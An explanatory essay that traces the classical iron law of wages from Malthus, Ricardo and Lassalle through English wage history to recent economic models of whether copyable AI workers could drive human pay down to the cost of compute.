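# The iron law of wages and AI: will human pay fall to the cost of compute?

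## The classical theory that wages return to subsistence

The iron law of wages, a theory from nineteenth-century economics, holds that pay always returns to the level that just keeps workers alive and their numbers constant. Better pay leads workers to have more children, and some years later more workers compete for the same work. The German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle named the theory in 1863, but the reasoning came from two British economists, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo. It seemed almost self-evident to able people, but it failed as a forecast. Some economists and AI researchers now make a similar argument in which the new workers are machines. If AI systems can do any job and are cheap to copy, they argue, human pay may fall to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

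### The population loop

Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population, if nothing checks it, doubles every twenty-five years, as he believed it had in the United States, and that food grows more slowly. He supposed that Britain's farms could increase their output every twenty-five years by as much as they then produced, though he thought this far too generous. At those rates, an island with seven million people and just enough food would, after a century, have 112 million people and food for 35 million.

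Population cannot outgrow its food supply for long, and Malthus used wages to explain what holds it back. In his example, population rises from seven million to seven and a half or eight million before the food supply grows. There are now more laborers than jobs, so wages fall while food prices rise. Poor couples put off marriage, families struggle to raise their children, and population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labor encourages farmers to hire more hands, plough new land and manure existing fields, until the food supply catches up. Laborers are then tolerably comfortable again, and the cycle repeats.

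Malthus conceded that nobody had properly observed this cycle. He blamed historians for writing about the upper classes. He also pointed out that money wages often stay flat while food prices gradually rise, which hides the fall in what the wage will buy.

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo distinguished the market price of labor, which supply and demand set from day to day, from its natural price, which enables laborers to "subsist and to perpetuate their race, without either increase or diminution". Economists now call the natural price the subsistence wage. In his account, when the market price is above the natural price, workers raise large families, the supply of labor grows and pay falls, sometimes to below the natural price. When the market price is below it, poverty reduces the number of workers until pay recovers.

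### Why more workers means lower pay

More workers also produce more, so it isn't obvious that pay has to fall. The modern explanation uses the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more worker. In a competitive market this equals the wage, because employers keep hiring until another worker would add no more than he costs. Whether the marginal product falls as the number of workers rises depends on the other inputs. For Malthus and Ricardo, the input that mattered was land, which is a fixed factor, meaning that investment cannot increase its supply.

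Suppose output is the square root of the product of land and workers, land is fixed at 100 units, workers are paid their marginal product, and the subsistence wage is 0.5. The wage is then half the square root of land per worker. With 25 workers, each has 4 units of land and the wage is 1. That is twice subsistence, so more children survive and eventually work on the same 100 units. With less land per worker, each additional worker adds less output and the wage falls. At 100 workers it reaches 0.5 and the population stops growing.

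If an invention then doubles what any combination of land and workers can produce, the wage jumps back to 1, and workers are well off for a generation or so. But the population grows again, and the wage falls until there are 400 workers, each earning 0.5.

| Stage | Workers | Output | Wage | Total wages | Rent to landowners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few workers | 25 | 50 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
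| Population has grown | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Productivity doubles | 100 | 200 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Population has grown again | 400 | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 200 |

The invention ends up supporting four times as many people, none better off than before, while the landowners' income quadruples. Ricardo drew the same contrast with wheat. A laborer earning £24 a year can buy six quarters of wheat at £4 a quarter. If a growing population pushes farming onto worse soil and wheat rises to £5, his pay might rise to £25, which buys only five quarters. He is poorer despite the higher wage, while the landlord gains in both money and wheat.

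The example's pessimistic result comes entirely from the fixed land. "Returns to scale" describes how output changes when all the inputs that can be increased grow in the same proportion. Output may grow in that proportion (constant returns), by less (decreasing) or by more (increasing). Here only the number of workers can grow, and four times the workers produce only twice the output, so returns are decreasing. If land could quadruple too, output would quadruple and the wage would stay the same.

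Land and workers are complements in this example, meaning that each makes the other more productive. If the 100 workers had 400 units of land at the original productivity, their wage would double to 1. The workers are substitutes for one another because any of them can replace any other, so a newcomer lowers every worker's pay.

### What Ricardo allowed for

Ricardo was less rigid than his reputation suggests, because he thought subsistence depended on "the habits and customs of the people" rather than on a biological minimum. An English laborer who could afford only potatoes and a mud cabin would think his wages were below the natural rate, though workers elsewhere raised families on as much. Ricardo hoped that workers everywhere would acquire a taste for comforts, because people who insist on a decent standard of living before they marry have fewer children.

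Defining subsistence by custom is humane, but if the customary minimum rises with every increase in pay, then any wage can count as subsistence and no evidence could count against the law. In the testable version of the theory, the customary minimum moves slowly and pay keeps returning to it.

Ricardo's other qualification is that pay can stay above the natural rate "for an indefinite period" so long as capital keeps growing. He used "capital" to mean the tools, machinery, materials, food and clothing that employers need to put people to work. Each addition to capital raises the demand for labor before population has caught up with the last one. Workers gain most when machinery makes their necessities cheaper, and Ricardo wrote that pay then sinks back only after a great addition to the population. In new colonies with plenty of fertile land, capital might even double faster than the population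 could.

Ricardo saw that growing capital could keep wages above subsistence, but he did not expect this to last in an old country. With good land scarce, each new portion of capital yields less, so capital might grow by 2 percent a year, then 1½, then 1, then not at all. Wages would fall as this growth slowed, until they only just maintained the existing population.

### Lassalle's slogan and Marx's objection

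Most of these qualifications disappeared when the argument entered politics. In 1863, Lassalle wrote an Open Letter to a workers' committee in Leipzig that had asked for his views. In the letter, excerpted in English as *Socialist View of the Results of the Free Market Economy*, he described an "iron and cruel law" that holds the average wage to what a people needs to live and reproduce in its accustomed manner. Pay might move slightly above or below that level, he argued, but never for long, and everything labor produced beyond it went to the employer. He thought cheaper goods might help workers as consumers for a time, but that under the law this gain would disappear too.

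Lassalle told his readers to ask anyone who offered to improve the workers' condition whether he accepted the iron law. Anyone who rejected it, he said, was a fraud or an ignoramus, and they should turn their backs on anyone who accepted it but could not say how he would abolish it. Lassalle also claimed that every economist of note agreed with him, including Ricardo, although Ricardo had written that wages could stay above their natural rate for an "indefinite period".

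After Lassalle's death, the slogan entered the draft program of the German workers' party. Marx attacked it in *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), writing that Lassalle had contributed only the word "iron", which he took from a poem by Goethe. The rest, Marx argued, was Malthus's theory of population. If that theory was right, abolishing wage labor would not abolish the law, because population would press on the food supply in any society. Marx noted that economists had been arguing for fifty years that socialism could only spread poverty evenly.

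The worked example supports his logic. If there were no landowners and 100 workers shared the whole output of 100, each would get 1. That is above subsistence, so the population would grow until it reached 400, when an output of 200 would again give each person 0.5. Common ownership would therefore lead to a larger population with the same standard of living.

Marx's main complaint was about wage labor itself. He held that a wage is the price of the worker's capacity to work, which he called labor power, and that employers profit because part of the working day goes unpaid, whether the pay is good or bad. He compared objecting only to low wages to slaves rebelling because slavery keeps their rations small. Unlike Lassalle's case, this moral and theoretical case against wage labor doesn't depend on any forecast about the level of pay. By the 1890s even a sympathetic socialist, Eduard Bernstein,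 judged in *Ferdinand Lassalle* that the law suited an age of small workshops and that modern industry had made it outdated.

### Six centuries of English wages

The law described England fairly well for a long time. The CORE Econ textbook unit *Technology and incentives* compares a real wage index by the economic historian Robert Allen with population estimates.

| Year | Population (millions) | Real wage index |
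| --- | --- | --- |
| 1315 | 5.6 | 60 |
| 1455 | 2.3 | 93 |
| 1615 | 4.7 | 57 |
| 1745 | 6.1 | 91 |
| 1805 | 9.1 | 72 |
| 1865 | 19.7 | 100 |

Plague more than halved the population after 1315, and the survivors' wages rose by half. When the population recovered, wages fell back to their earlier level. The sixty years before 1805 also seem to fit the Malthusian pattern. But between 1805 and 1865, the population more than doubled and the wage still rose by 39 percent. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, cites an estimate that in the pre-industrial economy a 1 percent increase in population lowered wages by about 0.7 percent. At that rate, population growth over those sixty years would have cut wages by roughly two-fifths.

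The improvement was slow to arrive. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, estimated that output per worker grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage grew by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who had described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

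Crafts finds a milder pause in newer data, with output per worker rising by 43.9 percent and real earnings by 27.1 percent from 1770 to 1840. He also disputes Allen's finding that the labor share, the fraction of total income that goes to wages, fell sharply in the first half of the century. They disagree largely about which prices to use when adjusting wages for inflation, and the answer affects estimates of who gained from early industry. Both sets of figures give the iron law little support, since they show pay rising slowly during the fastest population growth England had known.

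When Allen reran his model of the British economy with no population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared. But population growth alone can't explain the pause, because the population grew as fast after 1860 as in the first half of the century, and wages rose anyway. Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new techniques required cities, housing and machinery, and labor was a poor substitute for any of these. Capital was therefore scarce at first, and profits soared. Owners reinvested part of their profits, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity. This mechanism is consistent with Ricardo's theory, though he would not have expected it to last as long as it did.

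Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, give population more of the blame. They estimate that population could grow by 0.4 percent a year before 1760 without pushing real wages down, and by 1.5 percent afterwards. Actual growth peaked at 1.5 percent around the end of the Napoleonic Wars, so technology improved only just fast enough to keep population growth from lowering wages. When they simulate wages with the old limit, wages fall by 1840 to 12 percent of their 1780 level. The simulation gives a sense of how much the new productivity had to offset, but they don't offer it as a realistic history, because people would have stopped marrying, or died, well before then. Their model also leaves out any effect of population on invention.

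A wage equation in Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, shows what had to change. It is the worked example in a more general form:

wage = (1 − α) × productivity × (land ÷ workers)^α

Here α measures how much land matters in production. With land fixed, the wage grows at the rate of productivity growth minus α times the growth rate of the workforce. If α is one half, as in the example, and the workforce grows by 2 percent a year, productivity has to grow by 1 percent a year to keep the wage level. A single invention, however large, only postpones the return to subsistence. The wage stays above subsistence if productivity keeps growing fast enough, or if workforce growth slows enough.

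Productivity growth sped up first. Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth in England before 1600, then growth of about 2 percent per decade until 1800 and 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. Over the same period, coal and steam made land less important, which lowered α, so adding workers reduced wages much less. Quadrupling the number of workers halves the wage when α is one half, but lowers it by only 13 percent when α is one tenth.

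Growth in the number of workers slowed later. The link from pay to population had always been weaker than Lassalle's word "iron" implied. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, so even before industrialization England needed more than a century to recover half of the population lost to a plague. Crafts and Mills find that the link weakened further after 1760, as births responded less to earnings and deaths no longer responded measurably. Then, as industrial countries grew richer, their birth rates fell, although Malthus, Ricardo and Lassalle had all expected better-paid parents to have more children.

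## How copyable AI workers brought the argument back

The owner of a fully trained AI worker could copy it whenever the copy would earn more than it cost, so falling birth rates would not limit the number of such workers.

The economist Robin Hanson worked through an early version of this idea in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagined "uploads", computer models of particular human brains that behave like the originals. An upload who works as a contract lawyer might agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living, even after repaying a loan for its brain and body. Even if only a few uploads think this way, they keep copying themselves until contract lawyers earn the lowest wage that any of them will accept. Their numbers can grow as fast as factories can build the hardware and investors will pay for it. Hanson still expected total wealth to rise, and he advised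 people to own assets other than their ability to work.

Hanson then built a growth model with machine workers in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). At first computers cost too much to replace people, and human wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers are worth building, investors build them until a worker earns no more than it costs to own the equivalent computer. From then on, wages fall with computer prices. In his example, those prices halve every two years, and economic growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 percent a year. Wages might fall below what people need to live on if machines cost less to keep running. Hanson wrote that "Malthusian and Ricardian" analysis of population and wages might become appropriate again.

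### The race between automation and capital

Hanson's simplest model goes from no machine workers to mass replacement all at once. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, follow the change task by task, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can do. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. Walking over rough ground, which people do without thinking, takes far more than adding up a spreadsheet. In the model, machines can do every task below some threshold of complexity at any moment, and only people can do the rest. The threshold rises exponentially, as computing power has.

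The tasks are complements, so having plenty of one is little use without the others. As long as some tasks need people, the human part of the work becomes more valuable as the number of machines grows.

Automating another task affects wages in two ways. It raises output, because plentiful machines replace scarce people, and this makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also leaves the same number of people with fewer tasks to share, so each person adds less to output. The first effect is larger early on, so wages rise, but the second later outweighs it and wages fall.

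Wages can fall a long way before machines can do everything. In the model, labor stops being scarce when the ratio of automated tasks to human tasks reaches the amount of capital per worker. With ten units of capital per worker, this happens when machines can do about 91 percent (ten elevenths) of all tasks. In one example with that much capital, wages rise sharply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent. There are then too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people have to do the same work as machines for what a machine costs to use, and competition brings everyone else's pay down to that level.

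Saving counteracts this, because automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and the extra machines make human work scarce again. If human tasks never run out completely, wages depend on whether automation or investment moves faster. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages grow fastest, at 18 percent a year, when the share of tasks that need people shrinks by 9 percent a year. Wages grow more slowly if automation is slower, because productivity gains are smaller, or if it is faster, because investment can't keep up. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, wages end up at the machine level.

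They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks that need people | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1 percent a year and never run out | Rise forever, by roughly 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

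Both AGI scenarios assume that task complexity has an upper limit, on the grounds that the human brain has finite computing capacity. A rising automation threshold must eventually pass that limit. After that, another worker adds only what another unit of capital would add, however much people have saved. In the simulations, the wage starts at about 1.40 and ends at 0.50, while output goes on to grow by 18 percent a year. If complexity has no limit, some tasks always need people, and wages may rise forever, as long as enough hard tasks remain for investment to keep pace with automation.

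A government could also hold automation back. Korinek and Suh calculate that if it did so from year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario, wages would keep growing, but the economy would eventually forgo almost all of the output it could have had.

After the collapse, wages stay flat in these simulations. They rise again if AI also automates research, because faster invention makes both people and machines more productive. A factor in fixed supply, such as minerals or energy, has the opposite effect. When Korinek and Suh assign such a factor a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after 25 years. Capital then accumulates until its return just covers depreciation and the reward savers require, and the wage falls to that level too. Korinek and Suh expect both automated research and fixed factors to matter, but they have no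 model that combines them.

### Sharing the land with machines

The fixed factor is central to *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), an essay that the research organization Epoch AI published that January. Barnett's crowding argument is that if AIs can replace people in every job, running more of them is equivalent to adding workers. If they all have to share the same land or energy, everyone's wage falls, as it did when the human population grew.

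In the land example used for the classical theory, population growth stopped at 100 workers, each earning the subsistence wage of 0.5. Suppose somebody now invents a machine that can do anything a worker can and costs 0.05 to run. At first each machine earns ten times its cost, so owners keep building more until the wage has fallen to 0.05.

| | Before the machines | After the machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
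| Human workers | 100 | 100 |
| Machine workers | 0 | 9,900 |
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wage | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total human wages | 50 | 5 |
| Running costs of machines | 0 | 495 |
| Rent to landowners | 50 | 500 |

Output has grown tenfold and human pay is a tenth of subsistence. In the classical theory, hunger would now reduce the number of workers until pay recovered. Here, owners would replace every lost worker with a machine, so the wage would stay at 0.05. Barnett likewise concludes that the wage floor drops from what a person needs to survive to the energy an AI needs to run. He expects AIs to get more work out of a unit of energy than people do, since they don't tire or lose concentration.

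Better technology raises the wage only briefly. If productivity doubled, the wage would rise to 0.1, and owners would build machines until there were 40,000 workers and the wage was back at 0.05. Human populations took generations to grow in response to an invention, but the number of machines could grow as fast as factories could build them.

Barnett thinks that in the short run ordinary capital might be the scarce input, as land is in the original argument. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American rail network would be a huge job. But AIs could also help to build railways and invent better technology, so he finds it plausible that wages will hold up or rise for many years after AGI arrives. He expects wages to fall in the long run because he thinks invention must end. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would, over 30,000 years, multiply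 productivity by about 10^129, which is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows down and AIs keep multiplying, the shortage of land and energy pulls wages down.

Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He allows for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to hire people, and a period in which people don't fully trust AIs to manage things. These odds don't come from a model, and the 30,000-year calculation does little to support them, because a century of 1 percent growth multiplies productivity by only 2.7. Invention could run out that soon only if AI sped it up enormously, which may well happen. At the 18 percent growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations, output would increase more than ten-million-fold in a century, and land or energy could plausibly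 be scarce by then.

The forecast is about wages, not welfare. Barnett is broadly optimistic that people could live comfortably on investments, government support and charity, though he does not rule out their losing their wealth to expropriation or revolution. In the land example, the rent of 500 could keep 1,000 people at subsistence. If the 100 people owned the land equally, each would receive 5.05 in rent and wages, compared with 1 before the machines. If a few families owned it, everyone else would need help from those families or the government.

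### Full automation without falling wages

Two weeks after Barnett's essay, the economist Philip Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) examined how much of the pessimism depends on the fixed factor. By full automation he means, roughly, that machines can do every job at an affordable cost, whether or not they are used for every job. Almost any economic model implies that this would greatly increase output but greatly reduce labor's share of it, so theory alone doesn't settle whether wages would rise or fall.

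In his analysis, the answer depends on returns to scale and on how closely machines substitute for people. Perfect substitutes can replace people at a constant rate, while imperfect substitutes can produce without people but are more productive with them. He assumes that machines become abundant and that technology specific to human workers does not improve.

| Returns to scale | Imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
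| --- | --- | --- |
| Decreasing | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Wages are sure to fall only when perfect substitution comes with decreasing returns, as in the land example.

Under constant returns, adding machines raises pay if they complement workers even slightly. One of Trammell's formulas makes output the square of (√machines + √workers). One worker with one machine produces 4 and earns 2. With 100 machines, output is 121 and the worker earns 11, although the labor share falls from 50 to 9 percent. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove a related result for competitive economies with constant returns in *Resolving the automation paradox*. As long as the labor share is above a certain level, further automation lowers it while raising wages.

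If machines and people are perfect substitutes and returns are constant, total output is what the machines produce plus what the people produce. Adding machines doesn't change what the people produce, so it doesn't change their wages. Trammell argues that if a kilowatt-hour of electricity let a robot do a person's work, it would be very valuable, and the owners of power plants would be able to charge a lot for it. This is his answer to the common intuition that no one would pay a person decently if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour. A person could still earn no more than the price of the computing power needed to do the same work, a limit called the compute-cost ceiling, but that ceiling would be high.

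The intuition probably comes from thinking about one industry at a time. If cheap robots enter a single trade, its product becomes cheaper and pay in that trade falls. But when the whole economy expands together, pay doesn't necessarily fall unless the new workers have to share something that can't expand.

Even if robots are perfect substitutes for people, where wages end up depends on how much capital a robot takes to build. The square-root formula from the land example shows this if we replace land with equipment, which investment can increase. Each worker starts with 4 units of equipment and earns 1. If a robot takes only 1 unit of capital to build, investors start building robots immediately, and the wage falls to 0.5. If a robot takes 16 units, ordinary equipment is the better investment until each worker has 16 units and earns 2. Investors then start building robots, along with equipment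 for the robots to use, and the wage stays at 2.

For this reason Trammell rejects Korinek and Suh's estimate of how low wages would settle. He says they took a standard production formula with two adjustable numbers, a "substitution parameter" and a "share parameter", and set both to fit today's economy. They then raised the substitution parameter to its limit and kept the share parameter unchanged. Trammell sees no particular reason to fix the share parameter, and says he confirmed this in discussion with Korinek. One could equally hold the difference between the two numbers constant, and the wage could come out at almost any level, so there is little reason to trust the drop from 1.40 to 0.50. This objection does not affect their finding that more capital stops raising wages once machines can do everything, which is also true in Trammell's version with perfect substitutes and constant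 returns.

He warns economists against the opposite mistake of assuming that more or better capital can't hurt wages if returns are constant and people and machines are at least slightly complementary. Wages can still fall if capital moves to uses that need no people. Suppose robots alone produce goods in one part of the economy, while people work with equipment in the other. Investors divide their capital so it earns the same return in both. If robots become twice as productive, equipment for people has to earn twice as much to be worth keeping, so investors move most of that capital to robots. With the square-root formula, each worker keeps a quarter of the equipment and earns half the wage. Doubling robot productivity again halves the wage again. Technology that makes human workers more productive can offset the loss, but in this example it has to improve as fast as the robots do.

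In a comment on the post, Barnett wrote that the conditions for falling wages (decreasing returns and close substitution) were almost exactly the ones he had given. Trammell welcomed the agreement but thought the movement of capital also mattered. Barnett's odds reflect his view that his conditions are fairly plausible. Trammell took no position on how likely they were, but said he might be more pessimistic than Barnett about wages, because capital could shift away from human work even without a fixed factor.

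They disagree less about incomes. Trammell also expects most people to live eventually on investments or redistribution, even if wages stay high. But many people have few investments to live on. In a later essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell notes that 42 percent of Americans owned no stocks in 2022.

Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation as long as the economy isn't too far from its present state, because natural resources, the fixed factor, earn only a small part of total income. The land example exaggerates crowding because landowners receive half of all income. If they received a tenth, a hundredfold increase in workers would lower the wage by 37 percent instead of 90, and it would take ten billion times as many workers to cut the wage to a tenth. Land's share of income might rise as land became scarcer, and then wages would fall sooner. Even so, crowding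 seems likely to lower wages only a little in the first years of full automation, and a lot only after the machine population has grown enormously.

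## Wages set by the compute that could do the same work

Trammell argued that if a kilowatt-hour could do a person's work, it would be expensive, so the ceiling that compute costs put on wages might be high. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out how high. In its model, a worker earns the value of the computing power saved by having them do the job. Even if machines could do everything, people might still earn a decent wage, because computing power used for one job can't do another at the same time.

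### Two premises and two kinds of work

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AGI arrives, meaning that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, though the amount may be too large to be worth using. He covers physical work by counting energy together with compute, and he assumes that extra compute can make up for a machine's lack of human warmth. He also assumes that compute, though finite at any moment, grows without limit.

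He then asks what would happen to the price of each kind of work if the amount of it stayed fixed while the economy kept growing. He calls work bottleneck work if its price would rise without limit, and his examples include producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science. He calls other work supplementary, and suggests this includes crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps the work of academic economists.

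Machines end up doing at least part of all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, its price would rise as compute grew, until a unit of compute could earn more there than in its current use, and the owner would move it. People can carry on working beside the machines, but an hour of their work is now interchangeable with a certain amount of compute. Leaving supplementary work aside, the economy's output is then

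output = A × (compute + the compute it would take to replace every worker)

where A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. A is also the opportunity cost of compute, the output that the economy loses when compute leaves its best other use. People and compute used to make each other more productive, but now their contributions simply add up, so

wage = A × the compute it would take to do the worker's job

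Someone who can do several jobs earns most in the one that would take the most compute.

### An accountant and a plumber

Suppose output is the square root of the product of accounting work and plumbing work. There is one accountant and one plumber, neither can do the other's job, and each does one unit of work. Before AI, output is 1 and each earns 0.5.

AI then learns both trades. It needs 1 unit of compute to match the accountant and 4 to match the plumber. If the economy has 95 units of compute, the two workers bring the total to the equivalent of 100. Output is highest when half of that goes to each task, producing 50 units of accounting and 12.5 of plumbing. Output is then the square root of 625, or 25, so each unit of compute is worth 0.25. The accountant therefore earns 0.25 and the plumber earns 1. Their combined pay has risen from 1 to 1.25, but the accountant's pay has fallen by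 half.

The labor share has fallen from 100 percent to 5 percent. With 995 units of compute, output would be 250 and the labor share would be half a percent, while the two wages would still be 0.25 and 1. In Restrepo's model, the labor share approaches zero because output grows with compute and wages do not.

That could take a long time. Restrepo uses estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18, so together the computers match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. Unless AI can do a person's work with far less compute than a brain uses, compute has to grow enormously before human work becomes a small part of the total. Restrepo cites a long-run limit of 10^54 operations a second, which would be more than enough for this.

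Supplementary work pays less than the ceiling. Suppose a potter makes pots worth 0.3, and AI would need 2 units of compute to replace him. Those 2 units produce 0.5 elsewhere, so nobody uses them to make pots. If his pots were worth 0.6, a compute owner would gain by switching the units to pottery. The potter is free from AI competition only as long as his work pays less than 0.5, so jobs like his can't provide ever-rising wages.

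Wages level off in this version of the model because more compute is the only source of growth. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, so that technology improves as compute grows. If compute grows by 20 percent a year and technology improves by only 10 percent because ideas get harder to find, output grows by about 30 percent a year. Better technology raises the value of each unit of compute, so his equations imply that wages grow by 10 percent a year, doubling about every seven years. The labor share still tends to zero.

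### How wages get there

The path of wages depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. Suppose the algorithms for both trades exist from the start and compute grows slowly from zero. Owners use it for accounting first, because one unit replaces one accountant but only a quarter of a plumber. As accounting becomes plentiful, the accountant's pay falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the plumber's rises from 0.5 to 1. At 3 units of compute, plumbing becomes an equally profitable use, and both wages stop changing. Total pay never falls.

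Now suppose 95 units of compute already exist and the algorithm for accounting arrives first.

| What AI can do | Output | Accountant's wage | Plumber's wage | Labor share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither trade | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Accounting only | 9.8 | 0.05 | 4.90 | 51% |
| Both trades | 25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 5% |

The plumber becomes rich because only he can do the work that everything else now depends on. Once an algorithm can do the plumbing, his pay immediately drops by 80 percent, even though output more than doubles. Restrepo expects the real transition to mix the two patterns. If algorithms are the constraint, a large pay rise may mean that a job is among the last that AI can't do, and the rise lasts only until AI can do it.

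### When AI gets cheaper to run

In Restrepo's model, a general improvement in AI doesn't lower wages, even though AI then needs less compute to do each job. Suppose AI now needs half as much compute as before, 0.5 units for accounting and 2 for plumbing. Each unit of compute does twice as much work, so its value doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The accountant saves 0.5 units of compute and still earns 0.25, while the plumber saves 2 units and still earns 1. Output almost doubles.

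A job's wage depends on how much compute the job needs relative to other jobs. If only plumbing's compute requirement falls, from 4 units to 1, the plumber's wage falls to 0.5 and the accountant's rises to 0.5.

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, comes to the opposite conclusion by taking the rental price of compute as given. For work where people and AI agents are substitutes, the compute-cost ceiling is then

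hourly wage ≤ λ × k × r

Here r is the price of renting a chip for an hour, k is the number of chip-hours an agent needs for an hour of work, and λ is the number of agent-hours that one human hour is worth. If both people and agents do the work, the wage equals this limit, so halving k halves the wage.

Both results are correct under their own assumptions. If AI gets cheaper to run in one trade that uses a small share of the world's compute, the rental price of compute hardly changes, and pay in that trade falls as Zhu predicts. If AI gets cheaper to run in every trade at once, compute becomes more valuable everywhere, and its rental price should rise. Zhu also notes that if the rental price stayed constant while algorithms kept improving, the ceiling on pay would eventually approach zero. That could happen across the whole economy only if something stopped the rental price from rising.

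Cheap chips don't necessarily lead to low wages. The cost of producing compute includes chips, buildings and electricity, but the wage depends on compute's opportunity cost, which is what it could earn in another use. Suppose that in the two-trade economy a unit of compute costs 0.05 to provide. The 4 units that could replace the plumber then cost only 0.2 to provide, but their owner can rent them out for 1. An employer therefore has to pay 1 for them, and the plumber can earn the same amount.

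The profit encourages owners to build more compute. But here accounting and plumbing expand together, so more compute doesn't reduce what each unit earns, and the plumber's wage stays at 1. So across a whole economy, wages fall all the way to the production cost of compute only if more compute makes each unit less valuable, as extra machines did in the land example.

### From $2 an hour to $2,400 a day

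Zhu illustrates the formula with prices from 2024 and 2025, when renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $2 an hour. If a leading model needs one H100 for an hour to match an hour of a person's skilled work, the wage ceiling is $2 an hour. Other assumptions about λ and the rental price give ceilings of $1 to $10 an hour. For simple jobs such as sorting documents, where a small model needs a twentieth of the compute, the ceiling is about 10 cents an hour.

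The rental price is the only well-grounded number here. Zhu gives a range of half an hour to two hours of chip time for an hour of senior professional work, but no measurement to support it. The values for λ draw on studies in which people using AI saved 14 to 40 percent of their time. Those studies are weak evidence of how well AI would do the work alone. Zhu presents the exercise as an illustration, so the $2 figure is not an estimate of what lawyers or engineers will earn.

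Actual spending on AI can be far higher than $2 an hour, or $16 for an eight-hour day. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the top researchers. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds that this usage has grown very fast recently.

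These figures don't refute the $2 estimate, because the $2,400 buys AI that works alongside a researcher, who may run many agents at once, and list prices include the seller's markup. The $2,400 would set a ceiling of $300 an hour only if it bought agents that could replace the researcher, and they can't yet do the whole job. They completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and failed at three-quarters of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

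A fairer test gives people and agents the same budget for the same job. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need very roughly $2,500 of labor, at $150 an hour, for each 1 percent improvement. On a small budget, the better agents achieved more than people did, but then they ran out of ideas. People became the better investment once spending reached somewhere between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. METR thought its setup wasted money on experiments, but didn't expect a less wasteful one to change that threshold much.

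The cost of running agents already limited what a person could charge for the easier improvements, but not for the harder ones, which agents didn't find even with much more money. In Restrepo's terms, the compute requirement for that part of the job was still infinite. METR published its results in July, and AI companies have since released stronger models, so the crossing point has probably moved.

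In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubted that AI would soon become cheap enough to replace people. They pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI scored 16 percent and people averaged 62 percent. That score is more than a year old and is a poor guide to today's models. They also cited a 2024 study of computer vision, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The newer figures from OpenAI and METR show AI doing much more, but also support the commentary's general point that costs differ hugely from task to task.

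Their doubts about the supply of compute have held up better. Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing. Thompson and colleagues note that the performance a dollar buys in ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year around the turn of the century, but by only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, and from 2014 to 2023 they improved language models far more than more efficient hardware did. But if progress in both slows, more computing power will require proportionally more spending, and people may remain cheaper than machines for a long time.

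### Whether workers gain as a group

Restrepo claims that total wages can't fall below their pre-AI level. To prove it, he imagines a small group of workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, moving to a zone without AI and working as they did before AI. Under constant returns to scale, 1 percent of the workforce would produce 1 percent of the old output there. The rest of the economy would lose their marginal product, which equals their wages. If total wages had fallen below the old level, the move would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so wages can't have fallen that far.

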